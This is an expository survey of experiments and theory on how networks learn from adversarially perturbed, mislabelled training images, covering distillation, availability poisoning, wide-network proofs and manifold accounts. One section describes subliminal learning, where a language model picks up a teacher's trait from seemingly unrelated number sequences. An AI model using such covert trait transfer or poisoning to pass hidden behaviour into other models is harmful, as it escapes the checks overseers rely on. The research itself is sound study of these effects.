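In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He used this network to relabel all 50,000 training images, then discarded every image it had labelled correctly, leaving 18,768 unaltered images with wrong labels. A second ResNet-18, trained only on these images from a new random initialisation, reached 49.7% accuracy on the clean test set.

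He then trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used it to label the pictures of clothing in another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. A dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on the clothing, with these labels, recognised most real digits. It did better still when Wallace first rescaled the clothing pictures to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits:

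| Training images | Test images | Source model's accuracy | New network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs the source model mislabelled | CIFAR-10 | 63.1% | 49.7% |
| Clothing labelled as digits | MNIST | 99.1% | 91.04% |
| The same clothing, rescaled | MNIST | 99.1% | 94.5% |

Wallace concludes that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He reads the original experiment as a special case of *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its outputs. Each label is the source model's prediction for that image, even though it looks wrong to a person. A perturbed cat labelled "deer" also has the source model's prediction as its label, if the attack succeeded. On this reading, the new network uses the relabelled set to partly reconstruct what the source model learned.

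Wallace illustrated the idea with 32 random points in a square of side 1, each with a random label of 0 or 1. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then moved the points by up to 0.12 in each direction to change the network's predictions, and trained a second network on the moved points with the new predictions as labels. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random guessing would match at least that many about 1% of the time.

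The original labels were random, so the only pattern to learn was the first network's division of the square. The example shows that one network's function can pass to another without any useful features. This is easy in two dimensions because the moved points can sample most of the square. Each point can move within a smaller square of side 0.24, and the 32 smaller squares have a combined area nearly twice that of the whole square. No practical number of images could cover the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image so densely.

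### Distilling weights or features

Engstrom and colleagues reply that a new classifier must be learning to use the same features as the source model, as they had originally proposed. It can't be copying the source model's weights, they argue, because the original experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures.

They explain Wallace's results in the same way. A moderately accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which often gives the correct label for real frogs.

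In this example, selecting images takes the place of the attack in the original test. An attack adds a pattern of the wrong class to an image, whereas Wallace kept images that, according to the source model, already contained one. These patterns can be robust. A green background, for example, covers much of the picture, and a small perturbation may not be able to hide it. His 49.7% result is therefore evidence that networks can learn from wrong labels, but not that they can learn from non-robust features. To show the latter, the label has to depend on a small perturbation, as it does in the original experiment.

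Engstrom and colleagues also doubt that matching a large network's labels is enough to reconstruct it. They note that d + 1 random points labelled by a linear classifier with d inputs can be enough to recover that classifier. (The recovery is exact if each label includes the classifier's numerical score. Class labels alone only narrow down where the boundary is.) A neural network can fit far more labellings of the same points, so many different networks may agree on the whole training set and differ elsewhere. They cite other researchers' failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random noise.

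Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations test the distillation reading more directly. Their labels matched the source model's predictions about as well as with ordinary PGD, yet the new classifier did not learn the correct classes. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the distillation reading can't explain why a classifier learns the correct classes from the PGD set but not from Nakkiran's.

This counts against the strong version of Wallace's reading, in which any large enough set of images labelled by the source model will transmit what that model learned. In a weaker version, the new network picks up some of what the source model uses to classify. This version is hard to distinguish from the feature account by experiment, because both predict a high correct-label score when the source model relies on useful patterns and a low one when the perturbations exploit only its quirks. Checking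 whether the new network repeats the source model's mistakes would not distinguish the two either, since networks that use the same features should make many of the same mistakes.

### Subliminal learning

One form of distillation does depend heavily on the networks' weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In a typical experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

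*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation, which is that if the teacher and student start with the same parameters, then under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters in a similar direction to the teacher's. Cloud and colleagues did not find transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested that shared starting parameters might be necessary.

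In a version of subliminal learning with image classifiers, the teacher is a small network with ten outputs for the MNIST digits and a few extra outputs that are not used for classification. It trains on the digits in the ordinary way. The student trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), three extra outputs were enough for the student to classify over 50% of the test digits correctly.

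In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind using random noise as the student's training inputs. The student scored 75.16% on MNIST when it started with the same parameters as the teacher, but 9.52%, no better than guessing, when it started with different ones.

Their analysis explains why the starting point matters. Let θ_T and θ_S be the parameters of the teacher and student, and let J contain the gradients of the extra outputs with respect to the parameters. If the two networks are close together, one training step of size η changes the student's parameters by about

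η · J Jᵀ (θ_T − θ_S).

The part of this step that points towards the teacher is proportional to ‖Jᵀ(θ_T − θ_S)‖², which can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays at the same distance. As it moves closer, it also picks up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits. If the networks start far apart, the approximation fails and this is no longer guaranteed.

Wallace's clothing experiment also taught a network to recognise digits without showing it any. His new network started from its own random values and still scored over 90%. It was trained to match the source model's answers about digits, and "8" means the same thing for any network that classifies digits, whereas the extra outputs had no meaning outside the teacher's own random connections. The labels on relabelled images also have a meaning that different classifiers share, so a new classifier can learn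 from them without sharing the source model's starting point or architecture.

More recent work suggests that starting the teacher and student from the same model greatly strengthens subliminal learning but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small language models on number sequences and counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student came from the same model, and in 19% when they differed in both starting values and the order of their training data. Among those runs, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for same-model pairs and 0.8 for the others.

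Experiments with larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to love cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of the model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few per cent for a Llama model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a Qwen model's ability to count letters did not transfer to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen model's answers and 9.3% after training on a control model's.

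### The same test with correct labels

The other rearrangement keeps the perturbations and restores the true labels. Nakkiran showed that its outcome follows from the original shifted-target result, because a network's training does not depend on the names of the classes.

In the shifted-target set, a cat perturbed towards "deer" has the label "deer". Suppose we rename every label in this set to the one before it in the class list. "Deer" becomes "cat", and every image has its true label again. Training on the renamed set should give the same classifier with its answers renamed in the same way. Where the old classifier correctly called a clean cat "cat", the new one calls it "bird", the class before "cat".

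The original CIFAR-10 scores therefore predict how a classifier will behave after training on correctly labelled images with the same perturbations:

| Share of clean test images | Answer after training with shifted labels | Predicted answer after training with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 43.7% | True class | Previous class |
| 16.2% | Next class | True class |
| 40.1% | Another class | Another class |

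Nakkiran pointed out the result in the first row. Someone able to make changes of length 0.5 to every training image could cause a classifier to call cats "birds" and dogs "deer" 43.7% of the time, even though a person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with the labels. By the same argument, accuracy in the second row should fall to 16.2%. These figures should hold exactly, apart from random variation between training runs, because only the class names have changed.

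This makes the test relevant to *data poisoning*, the altering of training data to damage models that learn from it. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a social media company could use poisoning protectively, by slightly altering users' photographs before publishing them so that anyone who collected them without permission could not train a useful model.

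### How far accuracy falls

Fowl and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within an L∞ limit of 8/255 and kept the true labels. They used two kinds of attack, an untargeted one and a targeted one that pushed each class towards the class three places later in the list. A ResNet-18 trained on the results had these accuracies on clean test images:

| Change to the training images | Test accuracy |
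|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| Untargeted attack | 6.25% |
| Targeted attack | 7.25% |

The networks trained on adversarial images did worse than guessing. Random noise lowered accuracy only a little, so the drop doesn't come merely from training on altered images and testing on clean ones. Four other architectures scored between about 6% and 11% with either attack.

The classifier had learned its training set. After training on the images from the untargeted attack, it labelled 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of the same photographs without the perturbations, which a person could hardly see.

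The errors also fitted Nakkiran's prediction. Fowl and colleagues found that the new classifier confused the same pairs of classes that the targeted attack had linked. For example, the attack perturbed images of cats towards the class "frog", and the classifier tended to label clean frogs "cat". Fowl and colleagues present these errors as a heat map rather than a single rate, so the result confirms the direction of the shift but not the figure of 43.7%, which was also obtained with a different perturbation limit.

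Tao, Feng and colleagues independently ran a similar test the same year in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021). They used a targeted attack, correct labels and the same limit of 8/255, and their ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.62% to 15.70%.

Nakkiran's L∞ experiment implies a much smaller effect. His shifted-label score of 40.4% with ordinary PGD corresponds, after renaming, to 40.4% accuracy with correct labels. The difference may come partly from the number of attack steps. Nakkiran used ten, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250, and their untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 16.53% after 50 steps and 6.25% after 250. If so, his finding that new classifiers relied more on shape than on the perturbations may be due more to the small number of steps than to a general property of L∞ attacks.

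An adversarially trained source model again works as a control. Perturbations computed against one left the new ResNet-18 with 81.79% accuracy.

The experiments also cover all thousand classes of ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on the original images scored 66.56%. Untargeted perturbations at 8/255 lowered this to 36.63%, and targeted ones to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the untargeted attack did less damage because it pushed images towards a small number of classes, so the added patterns did little to distinguish the thousand labels.

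### Patterns that have nothing to do with the class

Low accuracy by itself does not show that the perturbations contain features of real classes. Tao and colleagues also generated one random pattern for each CIFAR-10 class and added it to every training image of that class. These patterns contained no information about cats or trucks, yet accuracy on clean images fell to 10.12%. The network had apparently learned to recognise only the ten patterns, so it could not classify images without them.

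*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, 2021) offers this as a general explanation of such poisoning. The perturbations from several methods were almost linearly separable, which means that a weighted sum of the pixel changes is nearly enough to identify the label. A network can use this clue instead of the object. Perturbations designed only to be separable did as much damage as those from more elaborate methods.

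Tao and colleagues also found that easily learned patterns can reduce accuracy even when they point to the correct class. They perturbed each image towards its own class, so that the source model classified a cat as a cat more confidently. Accuracy still fell to 61.35%, probably because the new network learned to depend on exaggerated patterns that are much weaker in ordinary photographs. Perturbing the images towards another class lowered accuracy to 15.70%, so which class the patterns belong to also matters.

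The errors on clean images follow the pairs of classes used in the attack. This is better evidence for transferred features than the low accuracy is, because arbitrary clues would not be expected to produce those particular errors. When Tao and colleagues used adversarial training on the images perturbed towards another class, accuracy rose from 15.70% to 84.18%, close to the 85.18% they obtained by adversarial training on clean images. The visible objects still had their correct labels, so a network discouraged from using fragile patterns could learn from them. But adversarial training also restored accuracy with the random class patterns, so this result can't distinguish features from arbitrary clues.

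### Restoring the adversarial labels

Changing the labels to match the perturbations helps distinguish arbitrary patterns from real class features. A real cat pattern labelled "cat" should help a network recognise cats, while an arbitrary pattern is as useless under its new label as under the old one.

Fowl and colleagues made this change to the images from their untargeted attack, relabelling each one with the class that the source model now predicted. The accuracy of a new ResNet-18 on clean images rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. The four other architectures scored between 74% and 79%. These figures are higher than the original 63.3% for random targets, but the perturbations could be about three and a half times as large in L2 norm, and an untargeted attack moves each image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

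In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues used the relabelled images from the targeted attack but removed every photograph of a cat. The remaining images labelled "cat" were perturbed aeroplanes, yet the network trained on this set could still recognise clean cats. It failed on clean frogs because the removed cats had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to classify frogs as "truck", the label that perturbed frogs had received in training. The classifier had therefore also learned from the frogs' visible features, and it relied on these when no training images with the faint frog perturbation were labelled "frog".

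Restoring the labels brings back Wallace's objection, because the new labels are again the source model's predictions. To test the objection, Fowl and colleagues repeated his clothing experiment with harder images. They labelled SVHN's photographs of house numbers with their CIFAR-10 source model and trained new networks on them. These networks scored between 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10.

Fowl and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that the perturbed images contain useful features of the CIFAR-10 classes. But the SVHN scores are also three to four times chance, so a source model's predictions on unrelated images do transmit part of what it has learned. The two training sets also differ in more than the perturbations. CIFAR-10 photographs resemble the test images in subject and colour, which should make any kind of distillation easier. Nakkiran's comparison is better controlled because it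 used the same photographs and labels with two kinds of perturbation.

The researchers also tried replacing each restored label with the source model's full set of class probabilities. These contain more information about the source model than a single label, so they should help if the new network is reconstructing the source model's function. Accuracy fell for four of the five architectures, from 78.98% to 75.69% for the ResNet-18. This is only weak evidence against the distillation interpretation, because a strong attack makes the source model so confident in one class that the other probabilities may add very little.

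## Mathematical explanations of learning from mislabelled images

In the shifted-target set, the visible object and the faint pattern both predict the label perfectly, yet new classifiers often rely on the pattern. Small mathematical models can show when this should happen. The simplest uses a linear classifier, which predicts one of two classes from the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs.

### A linear example

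This example is an invented illustration and does not model any real dataset. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of one strong number equal to y and d weak numbers equal to 0.1y:

x = (y, 0.1y, …, 0.1y).

The source model is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training inputs. The only two distinct training inputs are negatives of each other, so the weights are proportional to (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The score on a clean input is y(1 + 0.01d), which always has the correct sign.

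An attacker who may change every number by up to 0.2 can produce

x_adv = (0.8y, −0.1y, …, −0.1y).

The attack changes the signs of the weak numbers but not the strong one, so the weak numbers are non-robust features and the strong number is a robust feature. The source model's score becomes y(0.8 − 0.01d), so the attack succeeds if d is greater than 80.

The perturbed input goes into the new training set with the label −y. The maximum-margin classifier for this set has weights proportional to (−0.8, 0.1, …, 0.1), so it has learned the strong number backwards and the weak numbers the right way round. Its score on a clean input is y(−0.8 + 0.01d). It predicts the correct label when d is above 80 and the shifted label when d is below 80. For an input with y = +1, the scores are:

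| Weak numbers | Source model, clean input | Source model, after the attack | New classifier, clean input | New classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 50 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | Shifted label |
| d = 100 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Correct label |

The two thresholds are the same because both calculations take the dot product of the clean input and the perturbed input. Relabelling only reverses the sign of the result.

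The new classifier's score also has two parts. Training on unperturbed inputs with the wrong labels would give −(1 + 0.01d), and the perturbation adds 0.2 + 0.02d. With 50 weak numbers, the total is −1.5 + 1.2 = −0.3. With 100, it is −2.0 + 2.2 = 0.2. Each extra weak number increases the first part by 0.01 in magnitude and the second by 0.02.

In this example, the new classifier learns the correct rule from every successful attack because the source model uses only numbers that predict the class. This would not hold if the source model also relied on random noise, as the earlier one did by using x₃.

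Ilyas and colleagues analysed a different model, in which each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. They proved that adversarial vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between the geometry of the data and that of the allowed perturbations. The model does not explain how classifiers learn from wrong labels.

### Perturbations made of training images

In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that a simple neural network can learn from perturbed images with wrong labels. Their network sorts images into two classes and has one hidden layer, whose units each compute a weighted sum of the input and then apply a leaky ReLU. This function leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Only the hidden layer's weights change during training. The proof assumes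 that training continues forever in infinitely small steps.

The theory measures the similarity of two images by their inner product, written ⟨x, z⟩, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding values. An inner product of zero means that the images are at right angles, or orthogonal. The training images must all be nearly orthogonal to each other:

largest |⟨x_n, x_k⟩| ≤ γ³ R_min⁴ / (3N R_max²).

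Here N is the number of training images, and R_min and R_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest. Under this condition, an earlier theorem by Spencer Frei and colleagues shows that the trained network has a linear boundary. Its prediction for an image z is the sign of

F(z) = λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + … + λ_N y_N⟨x_N, z⟩,

where every λ is positive. In other words, each training image counts towards its own label, and it counts for more if z resembles it.

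The strongest attack on a linear boundary moves straight across it. For an image with target label t, the perturbation is

η = ε · t · q/‖q‖, where q = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N.

The vector q is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. A perturbation towards "cat" therefore adds a little of every training cat and subtracts a little of every training dog, so it can contain features of a class even though it looks like noise. Because the boundary is linear, every image gets the same pattern, either added or subtracted.

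The main theorem describes a new network trained on the perturbed images. Provided that these are also nearly orthogonal, its prediction for z is the sign of

(μ₁t₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + … + μ_N t_N⟨x_N, z⟩)/(μ₁ + … + μ_N) + ε · F(z)/‖q‖,

where the μ's are positive weights from the second round of training. The first term is the effect of the mislabelled images, and the second is the effect of the perturbations. They correspond to the two parts of the score in the linear example. The second term always has the same sign as the source model's prediction, so the networks agree whenever it is the larger of the two.

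### Random targets are easier to explain than shifted ones

With random targets, the labels in the first term are unrelated to the images, so most of its contributions cancel. If z is slightly similar to many training images, the first term is at most of order D/N and the second is of order D/√N, where D is the number of values in an image. The perturbation term therefore exceeds the first by a factor that grows with √N, which is 100 for 10,000 images, ignoring constants.

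Kumano and colleagues conclude that when D and N are large enough, the new network agrees with the source model with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and have little similarity to the rest. If z is nearly a copy of a training image of a cat that was labelled "dog", the new network may repeat that label. The proof also assumes that the contributions to F(z) do not nearly cancel, so it does not cover images near the source model's decision boundary.

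With two classes, shifting the targets reverses every label, so the first term works against the second. The researchers show that, under similar assumptions about cancellation, both terms grow at the same rate as D and N increase. The mislabelled images therefore need not outweigh the perturbations, but the growth rates do not determine which term is larger.

A simple case can settle this. Suppose the training images are exactly orthogonal, all have length R, and are divided equally between the classes. The formula then reduces to a positive multiple of

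(ε − R/√N) · F(z).

The new network gives correct labels only if ε is greater than R/√N. The attack fools the source model on its training images only above the same threshold, as in the linear example. But the theorem applies only when ε is below roughly R/√(3N), about 58% of that threshold. In that range, the attack does not fool the source model on these images, and the new network gives the shifted label for every input.

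The theorem therefore explains learning from random targets much better than learning from shifted ones, although the shifted-target result is the better evidence for non-robust features. For reversed labels, Kumano and colleagues also assume that images contain robust and non-robust features and that ordinary classifiers use only the non-robust ones. This is close to assuming what the relabelling test was designed to determine.

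### Adding perturbations to noise

The theory makes a stronger prediction when the starting images are random noise. Noise contains no visible object that could interfere with the perturbation, and the proof does not need the assumption about cancellation. With enough noise images and enough values per image, the new network should agree with the source model on almost any input. It should also classify all the source model's original training images correctly, even though it was not trained on them.

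Kumano and colleagues tested this with artificial data. The source model learned from inputs of 10,000 random values with random labels. A second network then trained on 10,000 new noise inputs, each perturbed towards a random target, and recovered 99% of the original labels. It recovered 65% when trained on 100 noise inputs, and about 50%, no better than guessing, when the inputs were not perturbed.

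The original labels were random, so they contained no pattern that could help with new data. The second network learned what the source model had memorised. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the training set, but not useful features in the 2019 sense. The result fits Wallace's distillation reading as well as it fits the feature account.

The researchers also ran the test on real images, using a convolutional network with six layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. Their random targets always differed from the true class. The new classifiers had these correct-label scores:

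| Dataset | Random targets, L2 | Shifted targets, L2 | Random targets, L∞ | Shifted targets, L∞ | Noise images, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 89.1% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 61.4% | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 77.2% | 51.5% | 10.2% |

Scores are lower with shifted targets in every case, which is consistent with the two-term formula. The CIFAR-10 score of 51.5% is more than twice what Nakkiran obtained with an L∞ attack, so such attacks do not always give scores as low as his.

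The scores for noise images fit the theory less well. Noise should be the easiest starting point, but on CIFAR-10 the new classifier did no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from photographs for a network to learn features that work on both. If so, a linear boundary cannot represent the cause of the failure.

The researchers also tested perturbations that change only a few pixels. In the theory, such a perturbation is a sum of training images, restricted to the chosen pixels, so a new network should still learn something from it. On CIFAR-10, the correct-label score was 54.9% with random targets and 16.8% with shifted ones. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 10.5% with random targets, about the same as guessing. They suggest that a few pixels may not be enough to outweigh clothing that fills much of the picture.

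### Wide networks and ordinary data

Real photographs cannot meet the orthogonality condition. It implies that no training image is a weighted sum of the others, so there can't be more training images than there are values in each image. Two CIFAR-10 classes supply 10,000 training images of only 3,072 values each.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this condition by assuming a very wide hidden layer instead. The two theories differ in these ways:

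| | Orthogonal-data theory | Wide-network theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly orthogonal | Any |
| Perturbation | Straight across a linear boundary | One step along the network's gradient |
| Limit on ε | Shrinks as N grows | None |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Hidden units | Any number | A very large number |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |

Both theories cover only two classes and a single trained layer.

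The wide-network proof relies on *lazy training*. When a layer has very many units, small changes to each unit's weights are enough to change the network's output a lot. For a given input, training therefore switches only a small fraction of the units between active and inactive. This makes the effect of training almost linear, so it can be calculated.

The simplest version of the theorem uses the loss −y · f(x), which falls as the network's score moves further towards the correct label. After training for a time T_f, the perturbation for image x_n is parallel to

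(T_f/N) · [y₁Φ(x_n, x₁)x₁ + … + y_N Φ(x_n, x_N)x_N] + ξ_n.

For a ReLU network, Φ(x_n, x_k) is the probability that a hidden unit with random starting weights is active for both images, so training images similar to x_n have more influence on the perturbation of x_n. If Φ were the same for every pair and the classes were equally large, the main term would be proportional to the average image of one class minus the average image of the other.

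The remainder ξ_n comes partly from the network's random starting weights and stays roughly constant in size. The main term can grow in proportion to T_f√D, so longer training and larger images should make the perturbation depend more on the data and less on the particular network. This resembles Nakkiran's division of each PGD step into a feature part and a quirk part. But the theorem covers only perturbations that follow the source model's own gradient, so it does not apply to his combined loss.

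### When the two networks agree

The second main theorem gives conditions under which the new network and the source model make the same prediction. It compares two formulas. The first approximates the source model's score for an input z:

f̂(z) = (1/N) Σ_n y_n Φ(x_n, z)⟨x_n, z⟩.

The second approximates the score of the new network after training on perturbed images with random targets:

ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σ_n Φ(x_n,adv, z) Σ_k y_k Φ(x_n, x_k)⟨x_k, z⟩.

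Both formulas add up the similarities between z and the original training images, and both use the original labels, but they weight the images differently. The wrong labels are missing from ĝ because, with random targets, they contribute only noise. If T_g is the new network's training time, the two networks agree with high probability when, up to constants and logarithms:

- |f̂(z)| is greater than 1 + 1/T_f, so the source model is not close to undecided;
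- |ĝ(z)| is greater than 1/T_f + (√D/ε)(1/T_g + S/N), where S² is the sum of (⟨x_n, z⟩ + 1)² over the training images, so the signal from the perturbations exceeds the noise from the random labels;
- f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The last condition nearly assumes the conclusion, but it concerns two explicit formulas rather than two trained networks. It holds, for example, if z is consistently more similar to images of one class. If 70% of the total absolute similarity favours one label and 30% favours the other, a sufficient condition in the paper guarantees that the signs agree for a leaky ReLU with γ = 0.5. For an ordinary ReLU with the same split, whether the condition guarantees agreement depends on how the images are arranged.

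Larger images make the first two conditions easier to meet, provided that there are enough training images to limit the noise from random labels and that ε grows in proportion to √D, which keeps the change to each pixel value about the same. Neither larger perturbations nor longer training can guarantee agreement, because some terms in the conditions do not depend on either.

Kumano and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial inputs. They shifted each value by 0.3 towards +1 or −1, depending on the label, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A second network trained only on the perturbations agreed more closely with the first as the number of values per input grew. These data resemble the linear example without its strong number, so they do not test whether a network would rely on weak features rather than a strong one that indicates a different label.

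### How far the theorems reach

The required width is far greater than that of ordinary networks. With the simplest loss, the number of hidden units must exceed a quantity proportional to D²(T_f + T_g)². For CIFAR-10 images, D² alone is about 9.4 million. The requirement may be stricter than necessary, since 100 units were enough in the artificial experiment, where D² was 10,000.

Depth is a more serious gap in both theories. Their perturbations are sums of raw training images, whereas deep networks combine pixels into edges, textures and parts of objects. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only low-level features. Lazy training also leaves out much of what happens in practical networks, whose hidden layers can change substantially as they learn.

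Neither theory distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. As the leakage example showed, a robust feature alone can produce a perfect correct-label score when the targets are random. A theorem about random targets can therefore hold without any non-robust features.

How much leakage matters depends on how the classifier learns. In the linear example with random targets, a classifier whose weights are the average of label times input puts a weight of 0.2 on every number and is right for any d, even with no weak numbers. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the same set is right for d above 80, but for d below 80 its score on every clean input is zero.

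The theorems show that a network trained on the mislabelled images agrees with the source model. The wide-network theorem holds for any data, including data with meaningless labels, so it does not require the source model to have learned anything useful. If the source model classifies new photographs well, a network that agrees with it will too. The theorems support the claim that perturbations contain information about the training data, but they can't be used to decide between the feature account and distillation.

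The orthogonal-data theory also rules out bugs such as Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations. In this setting, all networks trained on the same data end up with the same boundary, whatever their starting weights, so any perturbation that fools one network also fools the others.

### The dimpled manifold model

A different explanation is based on the shape of the data. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and researchers often picture them as lying on a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of those combinations. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel propose that training first pulls a network's boundary close to this surface, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that the images of each class end up on the correct side.

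On this account, an attacker can cross the boundary by moving an image only a short distance away from the surface. This does not have to make the image more like the target class, which would explain why perturbations look like noise.

Shamir and colleagues also use the model to explain how a network can learn from wrongly labelled adversarial images. In a simple picture, the images lie on a horizontal surface, and the source model's boundary passes just above the cats and just below the dogs. An attack lifts each cat above the boundary, where it is labelled "dog", and pushes each dog below it, where it is labelled "cat". The source model's boundary already fits these new labels. If a new network trained on these images learns a similar boundary, it will classify clean cats and dogs correctly.

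The relabelled images do not force it to do so, however, because clean images lie between the raised and lowered ones, where the new training set contains no examples. Suppose we add to the linear example a number that is zero in every clean input, and the attack changes only this number. The number then predicts the label perfectly in the relabelled set. On a clean test input it is zero, so the prediction depends on the other numbers, which all point to the shifted label. Perturbations that leave the surface in a direction unrelated to the classes should therefore give a low correct-label score and a high shifted-label score.

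The dimpled manifold model can predict a high correct-label score only if it explains why independently trained networks would form similar dimples. Distance from the surface is not enough to predict the score, because Nakkiran's ordinary and non-transferable perturbations had the same size limit and fooled the source model about equally often, but their correct-label scores were very different.

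The wide-network theorem adds a further difficulty, because the main part of each perturbation it describes is a sum of training images. If the surface were flat and passed through the origin, this sum would lie on the surface, and only the remainder could move an image off it. The remainder depends on the network's starting weights, so there would be little reason to expect another network to share it. A curved surface is less restrictive, because a sum of images on it can point away from the surface.

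*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) cites experiments by David Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples on the data manifold itself, so leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation. Shamir and colleagues treat perturbations on and off the manifold as different phenomena, which makes this less of a problem for them, but it still limits how much their dimples can explain.

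### What superposition predicts

In Gorton and Lewis's superposition account, a perturbation activates many features slightly, and their overlaps with the target feature add up. The predicted scores depend on whether a second network stores its features with similar overlaps.

In the earlier example, 200 such features added a total of 1.0 to the target. In a second network with overlaps of the same size but random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the total is typically about 0.07. Attacks should therefore transfer well between networks with similar overlaps and poorly between networks with different ones.

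Learning from relabelled images requires more than transfer, because the new classifier also has to recognise clean photographs. It can do so if real members of the target class contain the activated features or if the two networks have similar overlaps. Otherwise, the visible object should determine the prediction and raise the shifted-label score.

The account is therefore compatible with both the original result and Nakkiran's, but it does not predict which one a given attack will produce. Researchers could test it directly by training source models with different amounts of superposition on the same data and comparing the correct-label scores that their perturbations give. If perturbations transferred well between networks with similar overlaps but had low correct-label scores, that would favour superposition over the feature account.

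### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all possible images that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise and change the pixels until the network's confidence exceeds that threshold.

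They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples vary. This was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but about 10 for natural photographs of one class. They call the difference exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a result, a network confidently labels as "cat" a vast number of images that no person would recognise as cats.

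A simplified calculation shows why this could make networks easy to fool. If a region has m dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the squared distance from a random image to the region is about

(D − m)/6 + a term that depends on the region's size.

With D = 3,072, the first part is about 509 for a region of 20 dimensions and 2 for a region of 3,060. Nearly every image is therefore close to the "cat" region and to the region of every other class. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had regions with fewer dimensions, and these regions lay further from random images. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions, far more than natural photographs have.

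Salvatore and colleagues respond to the feature account in one paragraph that does not address the relabelling result. They argue that non-robust features alone can't explain why the whole region shrinks to fewer dimensions in robust networks. If a robust network merely ignored some patterns, images could vary along those patterns without affecting its answer, so the region would keep those dimensions.

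This argument concerns why a small change to an image can move it into another class, whereas the relabelling test measures what a second network learns from that change. The size of the source model's "cat" region does not determine whether the nearest point in it contains anything that real cats share. Two networks could have equally large regions that extend from ordinary photographs in the same directions or in different ones. The argument therefore predicts neither the correct-label nor the shifted-label score unless it also specifies how the regions of independently trained networks are related.
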